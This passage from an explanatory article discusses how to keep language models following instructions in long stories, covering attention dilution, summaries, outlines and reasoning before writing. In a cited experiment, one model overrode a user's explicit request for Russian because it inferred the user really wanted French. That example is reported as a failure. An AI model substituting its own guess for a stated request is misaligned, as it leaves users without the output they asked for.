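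The argument for this method is based on the mechanism, not on a direct comparison with single long answers. Suppose the last request contains 200 tokens of instructions and a 1,000-token summary in place of the earlier chapters. Under uniform attention, the instructions start with 17 per cent of the weight and still have 6 per cent after a 2,000-token chapter, compared with about 1 per cent at the end of a 20,000-token story written in one go. The summary also leaves out many of the conventional scenes that would make a solution more likely.

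A summary may leave out details that the last chapter needs, so the story can lose consistency and style. If the user keeps the full text in the context instead, the model has those details, but the instructions have less influence. Either way, the user has to make more requests and spend more time.

An outline can also follow the standard plot, as the repetitive story plans in Jung and colleagues' experiment suggest. But a conventional ending is much easier to spot and correct in a one-page outline than in a finished story. An entry such as "the inspector closes the file without an answer" gives the model a specific event to write, whereas "an unusual ending" leaves it to fall back on its defaults.

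### Reasoning before writing

Reasoning greatly improved compliance in Camassa and Shiller's experiment. With it, GPT-5.2 went from following 57 per cent of task instructions to 92 per cent, and from 10 or 17 per cent (the paper gives both figures) to about 64 per cent on fixed phrases. Hermes-4 improved from 4 to 60 per cent on tasks and from 2 to 68 per cent on fixed phrases.

In some of the remaining failures, Hermes-4 identified the instruction but still didn't follow it. In one case, it identified the user's request for Russian but inferred from the French replies that the user really wanted French. In another, it concluded that it should answer "USA" but then wrote "EU". The first error resembles those that reasoning models made on altered puzzles when they assumed that the user had made a mistake, so more reasoning won't necessarily prevent it.

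In this experiment, the reasoning came immediately before a short reply. A plan that the model writes before a 20,000-token story is almost as far from the ending as the prompt is, and the story dilutes the influence of both. Reasoning should be more useful just before the last chapter, which is another reason to write in sections. Each round of reasoning takes extra tokens and time, but the last chapter may need only a short check of how the story is supposed to end.
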